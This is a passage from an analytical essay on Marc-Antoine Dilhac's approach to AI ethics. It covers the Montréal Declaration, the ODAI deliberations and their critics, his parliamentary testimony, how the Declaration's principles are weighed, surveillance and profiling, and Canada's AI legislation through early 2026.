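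Suppose a recommendation required schools to tell parents when they use AI. It would be relevant to the AlterEgo classroom but not sufficient, because parents could know about the system and still have no control over how long their child's profile lasts. It might also be impossible to apply in a school where nobody understands the software well enough to explain it. The tests make it easy to improve a recommendation, but they don't cover whether the school should have bought AlterEgo.

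### Who took part, and on whose terms

ODAI had nearly equal numbers of women and men, and 41% of those who answered the survey afterwards identified with a marginalised group. In other ways it was far from representative. People without an internet connection could not join, and Noiseau and colleagues report that 73% of participants had a university degree. They also report that 65% of survey respondents were aged 18 to 34, but they give no response rate, so this figure may not hold for all 611 participants.

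They reply that they were looking for arguments on which people converged after discussion, not a representative sample of the world's population, and that young adults usually have too little influence in politics. This is a fair defence if the aim was to find good arguments, but it is a weaker defence of legitimacy, and one of their own findings weakens it further. Common positions appeared across cultures, but most clearly in countries that held several deliberations and whose participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. The agreement may therefore reflect what graduates in different countries have in common.

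Indigenous participants from several countries made a more serious criticism in a separate session, describing UNESCO's consultation, and to some extent ODAI, as tokenistic. Some thought that UNESCO had already decided the agenda and the results. Participants also objected that their session came near the end, and asked UNESCO to include Indigenous peoples properly and from the start.

Noiseau and colleagues accept much of this. They know of no earlier UNESCO activity on AI aimed specifically at Indigenous peoples, and they acknowledge that the experts wrote the draft without asking these peoples. In their defence, they say they tried to include strongly critical opinions in their report and that more time would have allowed more sessions. They also suggest that participants knew how soon the report was due, which may have made them doubt that their views would count. That doubt seems reasonable,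 given the deadline.

Feminist critics argue that the ideal of deliberation favours impartiality over a person's own standpoint, and rational argument over lived experience. Women also tend to speak less than men in mixed groups. The ODAI team responded by holding two sessions for women and non-binary people, one for Mi'kmaq participants and others for young people. According to the team, these sessions brought out knowledge specific to each group and widened what counted as a reasonable argument. They probably also made it easier to speak. But men didn't have to listen or reply, so the exchange across differences that deliberation is meant to produce had to happen later, in the report. The feminist objection also still applies to the guide's rule that participants must support their opinions with arguments, unless a facilitator treats experience as a kind of evidence.

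Other critics see deliberation as a way of making technology acceptable by removing the politics from it. Noiseau and colleagues cite a consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant would not listen to opposing arguments and insisted that the technology existed only to control living things for private profit. The organisers eventually excluded this person and called the episode a failure of recruitment. Most ODAI workshops reached agreement, but the team encouraged facilitators to report positions that remained irreconcilable. This is an improvement, though nobody is obliged to act on a recorded objection.

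Martin (2021) takes the criticism furthest, arguing in *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* that liberal AI ethics, often inspired by Rawls, makes a capitalist technology look socially acceptable but cannot criticise it in depth. Public consultations do not help, in his view, because they leave out class conflict and the wider political context. Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020), in *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, make a narrower criticism. As Raso summarises it, the Declaration defines in advance the problems it is meant to solve, and so avoids asking whether some technologies should exist or be legal.

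Martin's version is hard to test, since he could treat any agreement among citizens as further proof of the veneer. The narrower complaint can be checked against the Montréal instructions, which support it. In the last stage, participants had to imagine recommendations "to allow a responsible rollout and use of AI in Quebec". A group could attach conditions to Vigilo, but it was not invited to conclude that Soline should have a human carer instead. The organisers could easily meet this objection by making refusal one of the options.

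### From the workshop to policy

ODAI is a better test than the Declaration of whether deliberation changes an official text, because UNESCO revised its draft afterwards. Noiseau and colleagues believe their report contributed to the second version. They point to its greater emphasis on global inequalities of power, local context, overlapping forms of discrimination, and the emotional and relational effects of AI, and to added recommendations on information and communication. Algora Lab also invited participants to an online meeting in October 2020 to discuss the changes, a step that many public consultations omit.

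Smaller groups could get their proposals at least as far as the ODAI report. Kids Code Jeunesse's *KCJ hosts UNESCO Youth Open Dialogue on AI Ethics* reports that proposals by young Canadians on climate and land justice for Indigenous communities appeared in it. It is less certain that the workshops influenced UNESCO's Recommendation. UNESCO's survey and regional consultations may have produced the same suggestions, and the people who credit ODAI with the changes also ran it. In 2021, they wrote that it remained to be seen whether citizens' views would make it into the final text. CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* records that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation that November, but that doesn't show which ideas came from the workshops.

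Evidence from national governments is discouraging. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined calls for public comment on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses. Academics supplied more than half of the Colombian responses. Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did little to reach a broad public and were not responsive to the comments they received. These cases show that collecting views has little effect when nobody in government has to answer them. A well-run workshop would face the same difficulty, although the cases were mainly consultations and so don't show that deliberation would fail too.

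Quebec did not keep to the Montréal method in a later public forum on AI regulation, organised by the province's innovation council. Lahcen Fatah, an ethicist of technology, wrote in the IRPP's magazine *Policy Options* that the forum consisted of speeches and a few brief questions from the audience, with no space for dialogue between citizens and experts.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) concludes from eight participatory AI projects in different fields that participation is feasible, but needs a budget and has to start early. For a city, starting early means involving residents when officials commission or buy a system, because feedback after deployment comes too late to affect the purchase. Indigenous participants in ODAI had similarly asked UNESCO to let them take part before the experts wrote their draft.

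## Positions on AI regulation

On 2 May 2019, Dilhac testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics for its study of AI and algorithms. He proposed that society first establish fundamental ethical principles, and then develop standards, regulations and legislation to apply them. According to the committee's *Témoignages* (2019), he did not say whether standards must come before laws, but his own team was starting with standards. It wanted to turn the Montréal Declaration's principles into industrial standards that would also affect how public administrations use AI.

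These standards would differ between sectors. For example, the Montréal Declaration requires that people affected by an AI's decision be able to get a justification in language they understand, including the most important factors behind the decision. A standard for banks might require a letter telling each rejected borrower which facts counted most against them, while a standard for hospitals might require a conversation with a doctor. Parliament could then make the letter compulsory and fine banks that don't send it.

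Dilhac's team was also trying to turn the principles into human rights for a digital society. He hoped to do this through a citizens' consultation across Canada.

### What a non-binding declaration can do

Anyone can sign the Declaration, and nobody faces a penalty for breaking it. Dilhac told the committee that it lists principles that people developing AI should commit to, and that it should guide those who write standards and laws. He compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 for research on human subjects. The Helsinki Declaration isn't a treaty either, but ethics committees and medical journals came to expect researchers to follow it. A doctor who ignores it may struggle to get a trial approved or published, even where no court would enforce it.

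Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher listed as a witness before the same committee five weeks after Dilhac (*Evidence*, 2019), argued that year in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that medicine has several things AI development lacks: a shared aim, long-established professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and bodies that hold practitioners to account. Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan professor who testified alongside Dilhac, made a similar point about a proposal to give technology companies duties of loyalty to their users, saying that such proposals seem to work best in strongly professionalised fields such as medicine and law. AI engineers don't need a licence that could be revoked. The Montréal Declaration therefore depends on later standards and laws much more than the Helsinki Declaration did.

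The comparison is also awkward for Dilhac's view of industry, because doctors wrote the Helsinki Declaration for themselves. He objected to companies writing ethical principles or legislation, which he said parliaments should draft, because companies' wish to write the rules can undermine public trust. His theory of legitimacy suggests a better reason. Borrowers, for example, have little reason to accept a rule about rejected loans if the banks wrote it, even if the rule is good. Unlike doctors, banks can't point to a professional duty to put the borrower first.

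Dilhac still gives companies a place in the discussion. Anita Vandenbeld, a Liberal MP, asked how he would stop public oversight from reproducing the public's biases. He answered that there was no miracle solution, but that computer scientists, ethicists, social scientists and industry should talk to one another, because discussion helps people notice the prejudice in their arguments. He admitted that this belief might be a philosopher's preconceived idea.

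*L'éthique au cœur de l'IA*, a report that Mila lists among Dilhac's publications with seven co-authors, also calls on ethicists, developers and industry to work together so that ethical reflection enters every stage of development. It explains the method behind the Montréal Declaration as well. The listing doesn't indicate which parts Dilhac wrote, so the report is evidence of a position he shared with a team. That position is compatible with his testimony, since a company can examine the ethics of its own product without deciding what the law should require.

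### Weighing the ten principles

The Declaration divides its ten principles into about 60 more specific ones, and the team added 35 public policy recommendations. Some of the specific principles resemble Dilhac's earlier work on toleration. Under these, for instance, AI must let people pursue their own conception of a life worth living, and nobody may use it to impose a particular lifestyle through oppressive surveillance or incentives.

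The principles have no order of priority. Dilhac told the committee that the last is no less important than the first, and that circumstances can make one more relevant than another. The preamble adds only that readers should interpret them coherently and take account of the social, cultural, political and legal context.

His example was medical data. Privacy is generally a matter of human dignity, but it may count for less in medicine if using the data helps improve patients' health, which satisfies the principle of well-being, and if each person consents, which satisfies autonomy. Suppose a hospital wants to use ten years of scans to train a program to find tumours. It may go ahead if the program would help doctors catch cancers earlier and the patients agree. Selling the scans to an insurer would fail the first condition, and not asking the patients would fail the second.

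The Declaration's privacy principle gives people extensive control over their data and leaves them free to donate it to research. A patient who agrees to share her scans is exercising that control, so it isn't clear that this example involves any sacrifice of privacy.

The Declaration's principles conflict when nobody can give valid consent. Soline, the woman with dementia in the Montréal workshops, may not understand that her family can check every conversation she has with her care robot. Letting them check could protect her well-being by keeping her safe, but it takes away privacy that she cannot knowingly give up. The solidarity principle could support either choice, because it calls for AI to support family relationships but not to replace people in work that depends on human relationships. Two families could therefore read all ten principles in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

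The Declaration has no rule for ranking its principles. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls criticised theories that list several basic principles without such a rule, because people then have to fall back on intuition. He gave basic liberties priority over his other principles. A team wrote the Declaration, so the missing rule doesn't show that Dilhac had given up Rawls's view, though he did defend the lack of ranking to Parliament.

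Leaving the principles unranked makes sense, because if privacy always came before well-being, an ambulance crew couldn't look up an unconscious patient's allergies. Dilhac could add that a legislature should weigh the principles for each sector after a public debate, and publish its reasons. Unranked principles can help legislators do this, but they are a poor guide for a company applying them alone, because it will be tempted to decide that the principle that costs the least to follow is the most relevant.

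In a few places the Declaration does settle a conflict in advance. It says that AI research should remain open to all, but that it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". The second condition is demanding, since it would cover a program that fraudsters are sure to use against hospitals, but not necessarily one with a small chance of being used to start an epidemic. A legislator would probably want to consider the size of the harm as well as its likelihood.

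Liability would need more work too. According to the Declaration, it is unreasonable to blame developers or users for harm caused by a reliable AI used as intended. This may be fair to a surgeon whose well-tested robot fails once in many thousands of operations, but the injured patient still needs money for treatment. A law could provide compensation without requiring a finding of fault.

### Surveillance, profiling and human enhancement

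Dilhac was more specific about particular technologies in an interview with the journalist Régis Meyran for the July–September 2018 issue of The UNESCO Courier, *Artificial Intelligence*, published before the Declaration was finished. Meyran asked about software that analyses video from public places and raises the alarm when it detects aggression. Operators were testing such a system at Châtelet station in the Paris metro. Dilhac said that if we accept video surveillance in principle, the only problem with adding AI is the risk of error, which he thought fairly low because humans decide whether to intervene.

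Dilhac was more worried about facial recognition, where errors are common and people may feel excessively watched. He also feared that these systems would use racial and social profiling. He did not call for a general ban on facial recognition, but he condemned programs that are supposed to detect a "criminal character" or "terrorist behaviour" in someone's face. He compared them to physiognomy, the discredited theory that facial features reveal character. His example was a program that Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford built in 2017 to guess from photographs whether people were gay. He said they meant to expose the danger and claimed a 20% margin of error. He said that using such a program would stigmatise people and violate their right not to disclose their sexual orientation.

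Dilhac objects to profiling whatever its error rate, but the number of innocent people it can flag strengthens his objection. Suppose 100,000 passengers pass through a station in a day and one of them is planning an attack. A program that misjudges one person in five will flag about 20,000 innocent people, and one that misjudges one in a hundred will still flag about 1,000.

These numbers also weaken his point about human decisions. Guards can carefully check a handful of alarms but not a thousand, so they will either ignore the program or start trusting it. If the program flags young Black men more often than other passengers, guards will stop more of them even though a human makes every decision. Much also depends on whether we accept video surveillance in principle. Software that assesses every passenger all day is quite different from a camera that someone occasionally watches, so accepting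 the camera doesn't commit us to accepting the software.

The interview's introduction calls for legislation, but Dilhac himself asked for an ethical framework for AI research. The EU has since gone further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, and bans using biometric data to infer sexual orientation. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. The practices Dilhac condemned most clearly are therefore now largely illegal in the EU, but there is no general ban on software that detects aggression, which he was readier to accept.

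On human enhancement, Dilhac did not think AI inherently leads to eugenics. He welcomed advanced prosthetics for disabled people but regarded the augmented human, with chips to expand memory, as science fiction. The same issue describes a bionic hand with a small camera that recognises an object and chooses a grip, which is the kind of medical use he had in mind. He gave these opinions in 2018 and may see both surveillance and enhancement differently now.

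### Do voluntary principles delay the law?

A company can easily sign a declaration, and a government can then cite the signatures as a reason to wait. In 2019, at the meeting before Dilhac's, where Yoshua Bengio testified, the Liberal MP Nathaniel Erskine-Smith said he wanted to talk more about regulation than ethics, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #145 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Sandvig warned the committee that transparency rules without enforcement can do harm by creating the impression that something has happened, a risk that ethical principles also carry.

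In his slides *Democracy, human rights and the rule of law by design*, Paul Nemitz (2018), then an adviser at the European Commission, assigned self-regulation and ethics codes to the United States and "parliamentary law based on ethics and fundamental values" to the EU. Dilhac could reply that his proposal belongs with the EU approach, since it ends in legislation and he explicitly told companies not to write it. The objection would then apply to firms that offer principles instead of law, but not to a university that offers them as preparation for law.

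Europe's history gives this reply some support. In April 2019 the European Commission endorsed seven principles from an expert group and gave itself a year to see whether companies would follow them or regulation was needed, according to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. A law did follow, so the principles didn't prevent one. But it took more than five years to come into force, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies more time to comply. Dilhac's sequence has no deadline and nothing to make a government move to the next step, which is a serious weakness if officials are reluctant to regulate.

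### Canadian law since 2022

Canada tried to legislate on AI with Bill C-27. According to Gowling WLG's *Antoine Guilmain*, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022, and it contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and new privacy laws. In April 2023, 75 AI researchers and startups urged Parliament to pass AIDA quickly. Their letter, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023), praised AIDA as a framework that later regulations and standards would fill in.

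Thirty civil society organisations, experts and academics asked the government to split AIDA from the privacy bills and redraft it after a full public consultation. They described the process as "biased heavily toward narrow industry interests", according to ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*. The minister had by then heard much criticism, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) discussed amendments in a letter to the industry committee that November. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

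Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who testified to the ethics committee on 26 November 2025, said that AIDA's last version referred to future regulations at least 70 times in 20 pages. Parliament would have passed the law and left officials to settle much of its content later. Under Dilhac's approach, the public would have debated the principles before Parliament voted, which is close to what the civil society groups wanted.

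Dilhac does not appear to have commented publicly since 2022 on AIDA, generative AI or the risks of advanced AI, and his seat on the government's Advisory Council is not evidence of what he thought of the bill. He did not help write Obvia's report on generative AI, *Un an après l’arrivée de ChatGPT* (Marchildon, Boine et al., 2024).

AIDA's failure left Canada with a voluntary code for AI alongside its existing laws, the outcome critics of voluntary principles had feared. Guilmain was less worried. According to the ethics committee's *Evidence* (2025), he argued that copyright, liability and data protection law already apply to AI, and that legislators should look for gaps before adding new duties. Quebec's Law 25 on personal information, for example, requires some transparency about automated decisions. The Declaration also holds that people should know when an AI has made a decision about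 them, but this similarity does not show that the Declaration influenced Law 25. Guilmain explained the law as a response to the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, which predates the Declaration.

In early 2026 Parliament was still deciding what to do about AI. The ethics committee resumed its study of AI regulation in January and heard from Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, on 5 February, according to its *Evidence* (2026). Later that month the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology was also examining AI's effects in Canada, according to its own *Evidence* (2026).

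By then some witnesses worried about dangers that standards for banks and hospitals would not cover. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told the ethics committee in November 2025 that countries should agree to stop the race to build AI that exceeds humans in every way. He also said that developers understand little of what happens inside today's systems. If he is right, those systems fall short of the Declaration, which requires any AI process that makes decisions affecting a person's life to be intelligible to its creators. If this requirement became law, it could keep many current models from deciding who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

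Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, asked for nationwide public hearings on what part AI should play in the country's future, according to the ethics committee's *Evidence* (2026) for 26 January. These hearings would resemble the consultation that Dilhac had hoped to hold in 2019. But Tessari L'Allié also warned that if a law takes two to five years to pass, legislators have to plan for the AI that will exist by then. Consulting the public first, as Dilhac recommends, would lengthen the wait unless the hearings and the drafting happened at the same time.
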